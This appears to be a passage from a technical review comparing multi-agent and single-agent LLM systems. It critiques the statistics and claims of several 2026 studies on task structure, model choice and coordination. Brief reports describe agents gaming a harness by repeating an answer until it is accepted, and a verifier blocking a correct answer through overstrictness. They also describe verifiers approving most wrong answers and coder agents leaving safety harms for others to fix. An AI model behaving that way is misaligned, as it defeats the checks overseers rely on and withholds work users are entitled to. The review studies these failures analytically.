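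That makes the Plancraft result stronger evidence than the Finance Agent result, because the Plancraft teams did worse despite the extra resources. On Finance Agent, some of the 28-point gap may come from the teams searching more. A single agent with 40 steps might close part of it, but nobody seems to have run that control.

### What the regression adds

To find out which features of a task decide the matter, Kim and colleagues fitted one equation to all 260 cells. It predicts the success rate from the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent score and five measures of coordination, such as how many extra turns a structure takes. It also has nine interaction terms. The part most relevant here is

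score = 0.430 + 0.250 B + 0.040 N − 0.236 (B × N) + other terms

where B is the single-agent score and N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The negative interaction means that extra agents help less on tasks that one agent already does well.

The interactions barely improve prediction. In cross-validation, which fits the equation to four fifths of the cells and predicts the rest, capability, tools and number of agents gave an R-squared of 0.360 (1 would be perfect prediction). Adding the coordination measures, the single-agent score and the interactions raised this only to 0.373. That gain of 0.013 is negligible, because R-squared varied between the five splits with a standard deviation of 0.170. The full equation also has the highest AIC of the four the researchers compared. AIC penalises needless complexity and lower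 values are better, so the full equation has the worst AIC, although the researchers write that it has the best.

The task affects the choice of structure more than the equation suggests. The equation has no term for whether a task splits into parallel parts, which is the feature the paper's explanation depends on. It also gives each structure one fixed value for each coordination measure, whatever the benchmark, so the predicted difference between two structures can depend only on the tool count, the single-agent score and the model's capability. An equation of this form therefore can't account for much of the difference in team gains between Finance Agent, Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp-Plus, which are fairly similar in tool count and single-agent score. The best team gained 28 points on the first, less than 1 on the second and 3 on the third.

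The cells are also clustered by benchmark. Every cell from one benchmark has the same tool count, so the 260 cells provide only six observations of how tool count matters. Kim and colleagues corrected for this and published the corrected results next to the uncorrected ones.

| Term | Coefficient | p, uncorrected | p, corrected for six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent score | +0.250 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
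| Error growth × single-agent score | −0.080 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Model capability | +0.126 | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Single-agent score × number of agents | −0.236 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Number of tools | +0.166 | below 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | −0.096 | 0.002 | 0.205 |

Only the first two terms still have p-values below 0.05. The single-agent score also remains significant after a separate correction for testing 19 terms at once, and the researchers take this as confirmation that teams stop helping once a single agent is good enough. But the term's positive sign only shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. The claim about teams depends on the interaction between the single-agent score and the number of agents, which has a corrected p-value of 0.105.

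The negative sign of the last term is also puzzling. Kim and colleagues interpret it as evidence that teams' inefficiency hurts most on tasks with many tools. But single agents are the most efficient structure, so a negative coefficient means that their efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows. The averages give little support to the published interpretation. Peer discussion beat the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while the coordinator lost to the single agent on Terminal-Bench, which has two. Kim and colleagues themselves recommend peer discussion for a task with 16 tools.

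### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is the rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This comes from the equation above, in which the effect of adding agents is 0.040 − 0.236 B. The effect is zero when B is 0.17, which corresponds to a raw score of roughly 45%.

The threshold is imprecise because the interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to almost 0.7 above it. The calculation also holds efficiency, overhead and everything else constant, although these change when a team replaces a single agent.

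There is a reasonable argument for some threshold of this kind. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers agents that revise their answers after reading one another's messages. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability *a*, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, one round changes accuracy by

(1 − p) a − p b

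which is negative whenever p is greater than a / (a + b). Suppose agents correct 20% of wrong answers and abandon 10% of right ones. Discussion then does harm once accuracy exceeds 67%. If they abandon 30% of right answers instead, the threshold drops to 40%. So there may well be a ceiling, but its height depends on how well the agents can tell good answers from bad ones, and this should vary with both the task and the model.

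Kim and colleagues tested their rule on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. They compared the single agent with the best of the four teams, chosen after the scores were known. With only 20 tasks per score, the highest of four scores is likely to be inflated by luck. If the average of the four teams is used instead, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases. It is right in all seven cases at or above 45%, but in only six of the nine below.

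Luck in the single-agent score causes a subtler error. When a single agent scores high by luck, the team's gain over it looks smaller. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that this makes gains appear to shrink as single-agent scores rise, even when the two are unrelated. In their simulation of the 16-case check, the rule would be right about 60% of the time with no true relationship. The original regression probably has a similar problem, because it includes single-agent scores among both the results and the predictors.

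They then tried the rule on tasks unlike the original six. A simulated customer contacts an airline, a shop or a phone company, and either a single agent or a team has to help. In the team, one agent plans and talks to the customer, another uses the company's database and a third advises on policy. Across the 13 cells that passed basic checks for technical faults, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The rule correctly predicted all ten losses above 45%. In the two cells clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

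A better-built team might have done better than the one in this experiment. The agent that planned the work couldn't see the tool definitions, and the database agent followed only a quarter of its orders for changes exactly. Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens account for 74% of its average deficit. With no token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two low-scoring cells, using 5.5 times the single agent's usual number of tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other. Still, both sets of results suggest that a high single-agent score is a decent reason not to use a team, but that a low score is a poor reason to use one.

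### Stable rankings and the 87% figure

Kim and colleagues make three claims that are hard to reconcile: that the best structure varies between domains, that the ranking of structures is stable across domains, and that their equation finds the best structure in 87% of held-out configurations.

The evidence for a stable ranking is a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation based on how many pairs of structures rank in the same order on two benchmarks, and 0.89 means about 19 pairs in 20 keep their order.

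The success rates don't show that stability. Excluding BrowseComp-Plus, the average tau between the other five benchmarks is 0.02, calculated from the published averages. The order of the structures on Finance Agent is nearly the reverse of their order on Terminal-Bench, with a tau of −0.6. The 0.89 appears among results about turns and messages, so it may describe how much coordination each structure requires. That order would be stable because a hybrid team needs more turns than a single agent whatever the task. This reading would remove the contradiction, but the figure then wouldn't help someone choose a structure.

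*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu's (2026) summary of the 180-cell version for Google's research blog, describes the 87% as the share of "unseen tasks" for which the equation identifies the best structure. In the paper, however, the researchers held out individual cells. When the equation predicts how a coordinator team running GPT-5 does on Finance Agent, it has usually been fitted to Finance Agent results for GPT-5 in other structures and for other models in the coordinator team. This tests whether the equation can fill gaps in a table that is four-fifths complete. When the researchers held out whole benchmarks in turn, they found absolute success rates hard to predict.

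A harder test used three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The equation made the same predictions for all three, which have the same score on the study's capability index.

| Structure | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Coordinator | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Peer discussion | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
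| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation ranked the hybrid team first for every model, and it was wrong each time. Using the hybrid team would have scored 7.7 points lower on average than using the best structure for each model, and with GPT-5.2 it would have scored lower than using no team. Always using a coordinator would have scored 2 points lower than the best structure. These errors occurred on a familiar benchmark, where only the models were new. The equation's average error for teams was 6.1 points. An equation with that error can predict scores tolerably but still be useless for choosing between structures whose scores differ by less.

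### Do model families differ?

Kim and colleagues also report that the relation between capability and score is almost the same for all three model families. For any given structure, the slopes differ by at most 0.023, and they conclude that the principles of coordination don't depend on the model. Elsewhere, they describe preferences specific to each family. On Finance Agent, a coordinator raised Google's score by 164%, Anthropic's by 128% and OpenAI's by 70%.

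Both statements could be true. A slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve, so two families can have the same slope even if one gains far more from a coordinator at every level. The slopes are also very rough estimates because each family has only three models.

The percentage gains exaggerate the differences between model families, though. A single agent scored 28% with Google and Anthropic models and 46.5% with OpenAI models. With a coordinator, scores rose by 46 percentage points for Google, 36 for Anthropic and 33 for OpenAI. The three coordinator scores average 72%, but the paper's overall average for coordinators on this benchmark is 63.1%, so at least one of the three can't be an average over a family's three models.

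On Plancraft, teams lowered the score in every model family. When two tasks are this far apart, the task matters more than who made the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, where structures score closer together, the effect of using a team differed among the newer models. The best team gained 14 points with each of the Gemini models and 3 with GPT-5.2. Independent agents scored lower than a single agent when the model was GPT-5.2. They scored 2 and 4 points higher with the two Gemini models, but with 100 tasks those differences could easily be chance.

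### When the winner changes but the choice hardly matters

The task looks decisive when benchmarks differ as much as Finance Agent and Plancraft do. *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used one model, GPT-4o, to compare two tasks that are more alike, since both involve combining evidence spread across several agents.

In the first task, agents predict whether a patient will die in hospital, move to a care facility, go home with support or go home without it. Each agent sees one part of the patient's notes, such as test results or social history. In the second, agents check a factual claim, and each agent has one sentence of evidence. Most of these sentences are irrelevant, so an agent with a relevant one has to persuade the others.

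The researchers tested nine ways of organising the discussion. They varied whether an instructor ran it, who spoke and in what order, and whether agents received full transcripts or summaries.

| Organisation | Patient outcomes | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Peers in a fixed order, with summaries | 59.8% | 84.4% |
| Instructor, agents in a fixed order | 58.8% | 85.4% |
| Instructor, agents all at once | 46.2% | 86.9% |
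| Peers all at once, last round's transcript only | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 57.8% | 90.5% |

The best of the nine versions differed between the tasks, and the rankings were only weakly related (rank correlation about 0.2). For patient outcomes, the three versions with a fixed speaking order ranked highest. For fact-checking, speaking order mattered less, but every version with summaries beat every version without them.

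An engineer could still use the same structure for both tasks. The instructor with a fixed order comes within 1 point of the best team on the first task and 1.5 points on the second. Peers in a fixed order with summaries fall equally far short of the best team on average, but the instructor with a fixed order uses only a fifth to a third as many tokens. A change of winner is therefore weak evidence that an engineer needs to change structure.

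The last row shows that a single agent did better than all nine teams on both fact-checking and patient outcomes. For fact-checking, the agent read all the evidence. For patient outcomes, it read only the summary of the hospital stay and reached 60.8%. Splitting up the evidence made sense for studying discussion, but it created a problem that a single agent didn't have.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent receives the same information, their messages can't add any information about the answer. Discussion may still help by giving the models more time to think, but so would letting one agent think for longer. A team can gain from pooling information only if its members hold different pieces of it, as the finance workers did after their separate searches.

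### A study in which the task barely mattered

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) found almost no difference between tasks. Three agents each wrote a complete answer. Then either a panel of judges picked the best, the agents voted, or another model merged all three into one. The tasks were 42 prompts in seven categories, including coding, fiction, ethics, mathematics and summarising. Judges compared each team's final answer with one written by Claude Opus alone, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team was no better.

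| Team | Final answer | Win rate | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong models and a weaker one | Judges pick | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Three strong models from different makers | Judges pick | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges pick | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Three strong models from different makers | Agents vote | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Three strong models from different makers | A model merges them | 0.18 | 0.31 |

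The win rates in the third column come from the same judges who picked the answers, which favours the teams whose answers they picked. With independent judges, the advantage of picking over merging fell from 0.63 to 0.30, but the order of the teams hardly changed.

Maryanskyy and colleagues estimated the variation between tasks at about zero, both in average win rates and in the differences between teams. The first estimate is unsurprising, because every team competed against an answer to the same prompt, which cancels out most of the prompt's difficulty. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because each team did each task only once, so a real change in a team's advantage would be indistinguishable from chance. The counts of wins are more convincing. Picking one answer beat merging the answers on all 42 tasks. When judges picked, the team of different models beat the team of three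 copies of one model on 38 tasks and tied on the other four.

The task mattered much less here than in Kim and colleagues' study, probably because the agents had the same job in all seven categories. They wrote one complete answer, without tools, for model judges to compare. Fiction and mathematics therefore didn't differ in how the work divides, unlike Kim and colleagues' finance and Minecraft tasks. Subject matter is probably a poor guide to which structure will win.

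The way the work divides might also explain why merging failed in this experiment but succeeded on Finance Agent. The finance coordinator merged reports about different things and needed all of them. Here, the merging model received three rival answers to one question and blended the best with the other two. Merged software designs also came last in Kanamarlapudi and K's experiment, where the agents had produced rival versions of the same thing. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An easy test would be to give the same merging agent rival answers on some tasks and complementary parts on others.

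### Choosing tasks by their features

Experimenters should therefore choose benchmarks by how the work is organised, not just to cover a range of subjects. The following features most deserve attention.

| Feature | How to measure it before the comparison | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposability | Total steps divided by the longest chain of steps that depend on one another | Coordinators help when it is high and hurt when it is low |
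| Checkability | Whether a reviewer can test the work during the task with the tools it has | Gates probably help more when it is high |
| Tool count | Number of tools available to each agent | Unclear; the one large study has one benchmark per value |
| Single-agent score | Separate runs of one agent with the same model | Teams rarely help when it is high |

The diorite wall has three steps that all depend on one another, so its decomposability is 3 divided by 3, or 1. The finance task has three separate investigations and a final summary, which makes four steps with a longest chain of two, so its decomposability is 4 divided by 2, or 2. These counts are crude, and two people may break up the same task differently, so it helps to have two people rate a sample of tasks and to check whether they agree.

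They should do this before seeing any team's score. Kim and colleagues based each benchmark's complexity score partly on how much teams had struggled with it, so the score can't be used to predict how teams will do. The two benchmarks that matter most also received nearly the same score, 0.407 for Finance Agent and 0.419 for Plancraft.

One benchmark per feature is not enough. Finance Agent is decomposable, but single agents also do badly on it. Plancraft is sequential, and single agents do fairly well on it. Decomposability and the single-agent score could therefore equally well explain why teams help more on one than the other. Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp-Plus are some evidence against the single-agent score, because single agents do badly on both and teams gain little. To separate the two explanations, the experiment also needs decomposable tasks that single agents do well and sequential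 tasks that they do badly, with several benchmarks of each kind. Otherwise a quirk of one benchmark, such as a faulty grader or an unusual answer format, can be mistaken for the effect of a feature. The institution study had this weakness, because its two benchmarks differed in too many ways to explain why their rankings were nearly unrelated.

Another way to separate the features is to vary one of them within a benchmark. A researcher can compare finance questions that need one company's filings with questions that need four companies' filings, or Minecraft items made in one long sequence with items whose parts agents can make separately. The researcher can also run the same tasks with four tools, then add twelve unnecessary ones. The grader, harness and subject then stay the same, unlike in a comparison between Finance Agent and Plancraft.

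The kind of thinking a task requires may also belong on the list. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adding agents beyond the best number sharply lowered scores on abstract algebra and formal logic, but did less harm on philosophy questions, which depend more on knowledge. Because the result comes from two models of about 70 billion parameters and a handful of exam subjects, it is a good reason to include both kinds of question in a test, but too little evidence yet for choosing a team structure by the kind of question.

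## Choosing models: the evidence that the model changes the winner

Testing whether the best structure changes with the model requires running the same structures on the same tasks with several models. Such an experiment might support two claims that people often confuse. The first is that structure affects scores whichever model runs the agents. The second is that the same structure scores highest with every model. The first can be true without the second, but an engineer who changes models can safely keep the same structure only if the second is true.

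### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, argues that capable models do best when they choose their own roles, while weaker ones need a rigid structure. The experiments covered eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and eight ways of coordinating. The abstract gives a total of 25,000 tasks, although the table of experiments adds up to 20,810. Dochkina reports results for four of the eight ways of coordinating:

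- **Coordinator:** one agent assigns roles to the others, who then work in parallel.
- **Sequential:** agents work in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, picks its own role and may sit out.
- **Broadcast:** agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices.
- **Shared:** agents all choose at once, with only a record of who did what on earlier tasks.

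In a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1 mini, Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. Dochkina then compared the best two with 16 agents and three other models, on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a security migration.

| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | +12.4% |
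| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | +12.2% |

Sequential won with all three models by similar margins, and it also won with a fourth model in the pilot. This is decent evidence that the same structure wins regardless of the model. The percentages are less meaningful than they look because the scale runs from 0.25 to 1. If it started at 0, Claude's 14% would become 21%.

The experiment doesn't show that choosing roles caused the gain. Sequential agents also read one another's finished work, which the Coordinator's workers can't do because they work at the same time. Testing a team that works in the same fixed order but with assigned roles would separate the two explanations.

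The claim about weaker models comes from a smaller comparison, in which eight agents either chose their roles freely or had fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina infers from this reversal that agents below some capability threshold need fixed roles. But two models aren't enough to locate a threshold, since they differ in many ways besides capability. Claude's gain is also tiny. Each solution gets four grades from 1 to 4, so a gain of 0.02 amounts to one extra grade point in every three solutions.

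GLM-5, the model supposedly below the threshold, gained 12% in Sequential, where agents also choose their roles. Perhaps it can choose a sensible role once it sees what the others have done. Dochkina also writes that models below the threshold sit out too often, but GLM-5's agents sat out 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude's.

A further experiment put 32 agents in teams with fixed roles. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.978, GPT-4.1 mini 0.971, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.689 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.357. Comparing these scores with those from Sequential gives only weak evidence about structure, because the two experiments used different numbers of agents and different tasks. Dochkina makes this comparison for Claude, which scored 0.875 in Sequential, and concludes that strong models benefit most from freedom. The same reasoning would imply that freedom hurts DeepSeek, which scored 0.829 in Sequential.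 A technical fault is worth ruling out before interpreting the gaps between models, because GPT-4.1 mini beat Claude by 0.28, Gemini scored close to the minimum of 0.25, and Dochkina mentions that rate limits stopped some models from finishing tasks.

A language model gave all of these scores, and no human graded a sample to check it. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour long answers. The judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 partway through, so scores from before and after aren't comparable. In the first series of experiments, GPT-4o both ran the agents and judged their work. Many scores are also near the maximum. On the easiest tasks, teams of 64 agents scored 0.964 and teams of 256 scored 0.967, but the larger teams had almost no room to do better.

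### The order in which agents speak

By contrast, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that the pattern of communication between agents determines whether a system is safe and fair, and that the model only makes the effect stronger or weaker. Their experiment changes only the order in which four agents (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) read 5,760 invented loan applications, with the last agent making the decision.

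| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 |

Every order was tested on the same applications, and differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. The pattern was also similar across models, with approval lowest when the risk manager went first. A chain's score from one order may therefore not hold for another. A bank that tested one order and deployed another could raise its approval rate by more than 20 percentage points without changing the model or the prompts.

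An approval rate doesn't measure quality, so these results don't show which order is best. They do support the claim that structure matters in every model, but how much it matters depends heavily on the model. Bajaj and colleagues write that larger models strengthen the effect of structure, yet the range shrinks by almost two thirds between the two Llama models. Their evidence for a stronger effect is that agents running the 3B model agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of earlier errors, while those running the largest models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none.

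These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of their explanation. If later agents almost never depart from the first agent's decision, the approval rate depends only on which role goes first, and that agent has seen nothing but the application. The range of approval rates would then show how differently the four roles judge on their own. But Bajaj and colleagues say the roles' separate approval rates are much closer together than that. A table of those separate rates would show whether they are.

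They also tested a parallel team, in which the four agents judge independently and a fifth decides. With Llama 3B, this team approved 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The chain with the same model approved 73% of applicants with low scores and 88% of those with high scores, so it did distinguish between them. With Llama 70B, the parallel team approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The parallel team removes the problem of speaking order, but with the small model it barely assesses risk. Bajaj and colleagues write that the better choice depends partly on the size of the model, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their title.

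### How the agents differ from one another

*Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues, 2026) independently varies how three agents are arranged and what makes them different. The agents label the emotions in short texts in nine languages. In a wide team, they work in parallel and take a majority vote on each emotion. In a deep team, each revises the work of those before it. The agents differ in their prompts, in their training, or only through random sampling. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed emotions and false alarms.

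| What makes the agents differ | Qwen2.5 14B, wide | Qwen2.5 14B, deep | Llama 3.1 8B, wide | Llama 3.1 8B, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 40.7 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 47.0 |
| Prompts | 40.7 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| Separate training | 52.8 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

With trained agents, the wide team leads by 2.83 points on Qwen (95% interval 1.91 to 3.77) and by 0.17 on Llama (−0.57 to 0.94). Shernazarov and colleagues don't test the difference between these leads. If the errors are independent, it is about 2.7 points, with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.9, so the model probably does change the size of the lead. But it doesn't change which team is ahead, so an engineer who chose wide teams of trained agents on Qwen would lose nothing by using them on Llama. Even the lead on Qwen may not carry over to other languages, since a test that treats the nine languages as the sample gives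 p = 0.10.

The method used to make the agents differ affected scores more than their arrangement did. Replacing prompts with training raised the wide team's score by 12.1 points on Qwen and 7.9 on Llama, while the arrangement never changed a score by more than 4.4. But most of that gain came from the training itself rather than the differences it created. On Qwen, three copies of one trained agent scored 9.4 points higher than untrained agents, and turning the copies into specialists added only 1.5. One Llama specialist scored 53.5 alone, slightly more than the team of three.

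The deep team's lead among untrained agents also depends on how the wide team chooses its answer. When Shernazarov and colleagues used the most confident agent's answer instead of a majority vote, the score of Qwen's wide team with different prompts rose from 40.7 to 45.1, level with the deep team.

### Comparisons on more models and newer ones

*An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures* (Bertalanic and Fortuna, 2026) makes an unusually complete comparison, testing eight structures with five small models on six benchmarks and running each combination three times. On arithmetic, with 30 model calls per problem, a structure that pairs each proposal with a critic scored highest with four of the models, but a chain scored highest with Ministral. The choice of structure mattered more on arithmetic, where the best and worst structures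 were 14 points apart on average, than on multiple-choice questions, where the gap was 4.3 points.

Ignoring the model would still have lowered scores only slightly. A fixed rule of using critics for arithmetic and a chain for everything else scored 1.6 points below the best structure on average. Trying every structure on a small set of labelled problems with 10 calls each, then using the winner with 30 calls, scored 1.2 points below the best. Testing each model separately therefore gained about 0.4 points over choosing by task type alone.

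Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger dependence on the model in *Same Context, Different Agents*. They ran seven models, including three released in autumn 2026, on 1,514 tasks that involve finding and combining data from files, databases and the web. The team has a planner that divides up the question, specialists that search for the data, and a verifier that accepts their results or sends them back. The single agent has the same tools. In the comparison below, the team and the single agent also have a written description of the data and a condensed memory of earlier steps.

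| Model | Single agent | Team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 63.1% | −2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.7% | 56.4% | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 56.0% | −5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.9% | 56.4% | +32.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.3% | 39.3% | +8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 27.7% | +1.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19.9% | 23.0% | +3.1 |

This is a large crossover. Averaged over runs with and without the two aids, the team lowered accuracy by 5 points for the three strongest models and raised it by 23 points for the two GPT-5 models. Across the seven models in the table, always using the team has a regret of 2.5 points, and always using a single agent has a regret of 6.5 points. GPT-5.5 accounts for most of the single-agent regret, which would be much lower in a sample without that model.

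Models from one developer can differ just as much. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on building a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Each model worked either alone or as a manager with eight coders. Treating more patients catches more cases but costs more. With every model, the team's program caught a smaller share of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another, so an engineer can't predict the gap from capability alone.

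Srinivasan and colleagues found that coders in a team often kept to their own part of the program and left harm elsewhere for others to fix. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program helped, although unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. When the manager also wrote down the safety requirements, the teams did about as well as single agents with every model. The same structure therefore worked for the whole family, even though the size of the problem varied greatly between models.

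Adding a manager can also lower a team's score. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of ten agents running Qwen3.8-27B scored lower when one agent assigned the work. On a task that involves locating a pollution source from measurements, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. The comparison used only one model, so it doesn't show whether a manager would also lower scores on this task for GPT-5.5, which gained so much from a planner.

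### Why a model might change the ranking

The simplest explanation is that better models need less help. *OrchBench* (2026) tests one version of this by changing only one thing about the model, how much text it can hold at once. In its simulated projects, teams beat single agents on quality by 0.302 when the limit was 16,000 tokens, but by only 0.007 when it was 128,000. A single agent with little room has to keep compressing its notes and loses information, while a team can spread the notes over several agents. But on the longest projects, with 100 subtasks, teams were still ahead by 0.362 at the higher limit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that helpers, parallel copies and messages between copies gave no clear improvement over one strong agent in machine-learning engineering. This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that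 a weaker agent would have benefited.

Capability can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same alone (21% and 25% without the two aids), but the team raised GPT-5.5's score by about 35 points and Gemini's by less than one. Sourati and colleagues trace this to GPT-5.5's habit of answering without opening any data, which it did on 54% of tasks. Gemini usually looked at the data but often gave up. To test whether the team helped GPT-5.5 just by forcing it to look, they set the harness to reject a single agent's answer until it had used a tool. On KramaBench, a set of questions about collections of data files, this raised its score from 22% to 40%, compared with 73% for the team. When the agent had to use as many calls as the team, it scored 38%. It typically looked once and then repeated an answer until the harness accepted it. The team's gain therefore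 came from more than extra calls, probably from having a planner ask for specific pieces of evidence.

GPT-5.5 rarely opens the data, which is odd for such a capable model. The cause may be the way this harness asks for actions. If so, both the habit and the team's advantage that depends on it could disappear in another harness, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Models may also differ in how well they review work or satisfy a reviewer. The gate loop in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026), the study of seven political institutions, is a possible example, and the transcripts of Sourati and colleagues contain clearer ones. With the strongest models, the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra's verifier could also be too strict. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Astra answered correctly in four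 calls when working alone. In the team, the verifier refused to accept a table labelled "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls the team reported that it could not determine the answer. These observations can't separate the reviewer's effect from that of the other agents, because every agent in a team ran the same model. A test would change only the reviewer's model.

A model that often gets the required format wrong should do worst in structures with many handovers, because the harness can misread a reply at each one. None of these experiments directly varied the rate of formatting errors. Bertalanic and Fortuna found that an average of 0.026% of proposals were unreadable, so formatting is unlikely to explain why Ministral did best in a chain.

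There is even less evidence on whether some models yield to authority more than others. The laptop experiment by Agachan and colleagues averaged its results across models, so it doesn't show differences between them. Bajaj and colleagues report error-correction rates that suggest larger models defer more to earlier speakers, but those speakers had no power to give orders. Shernazarov and colleagues measured a related tendency, how often the second agent changed the first agent's labels, in their deep teams of trained agents. On Qwen, the second agent corrected 2.5% of the labels and spoiled 3.5%, and on Llama it corrected 1.1% and spoiled 2.5%. A direct test would have a manager give the same mistaken order to workers running different models, and count how many obey.

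When a team mixes models, a ranking can also depend on which model holds which position. This may be why the better placement of Chen and colleagues' accountability tag reversed. Using one model for the whole team removes this effect.

### Which models to include

A good sample includes several model families and, within at least some of them, models of different capability. Kim and colleagues used this design, with three models from each of three developers. Testing only the best model from each developer would hide any effect of capability, and testing models from only one developer could make a habit produced by that developer's training look like a general rule.

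It also makes sense to choose models that behave differently, and 20 to 50 tasks per model are usually enough to identify how each behaves. Sourati and colleagues sorted their models by how often a single agent answered without a tool, gave up, or gave an answer that appeared in the output of a tool. Using a random 20 tasks per model, they put the model in the right group 87% of the time, and using 50 tasks, 92% of the time. The exception was GPT-5.4, which lies between two groups and was placed correctly at most 55% of the time. An experimenter could test a dozen candidates this way and keep those that differ most.

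The experimenter should also record the exact version of each model. *S-Bus* (2026) has a section on whether its results carry over to other models. That section first names the models as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives results for Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. It concludes that the best coordination method depends on the model, but a reader can't be sure which models it means. Developers also update models without changing their names. Using a dated version avoids this problem where the developer offers one. Otherwise, the experimenter should alternate between structures throughout the test, so that an update partway through affects them all.

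Reasoning settings can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.4 does no extended reasoning by default. When Sourati and colleagues raised its reasoning effort to medium, a single agent's score on KramaBench rose from 37% to 72%. Without reasoning, the best score for either a single agent or a team was 63%. An engineer who tested only the default would have recommended a team, even though raising the reasoning effort improves the score more at about the same cost. The same change did little for GPT-5.5, which still answered 78% of KramaBench questions without looking, even at high effort.

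The same setting doesn't mean the same thing for every model, either. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of company data tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17 points between low and medium effort and kept improving up to the highest setting, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 8.6 points and then stopped improving. Running every model at "medium" therefore isn't a fair comparison. It is better to treat each model at each setting as a separate model, and to test some models at two or more settings.

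### Checking the harness for each model

A fault that affects only one model can look like an interaction between structure and model, as happened with the doubtful Kimi scores on PinchBench. Even without a fault, the harness can change how a team behaves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that whether a lead agent contacted all its specialists varied with the harness that ran the lead. If each model runs only in its own developer's harness, a test can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. All the models should therefore run in the same harness, and at least one should also run in a second harness.

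Before scoring anything, the experimenter should do the following for each model:

1. Run a single agent on a benchmark for which other people have published that model's score. If the scores are tens of points apart, find out why before going on.
2. Give the reviewer a faultless proposal and an empty one. The model should approve one and reject the other, and the log should record the same decisions that the model wrote.
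3. Count the tool calls that the model writes and those that the harness carries out. The two numbers should match.
4. In a short trial of every structure, count unreadable replies, cut-off messages, rate-limit errors and scores of exactly zero.
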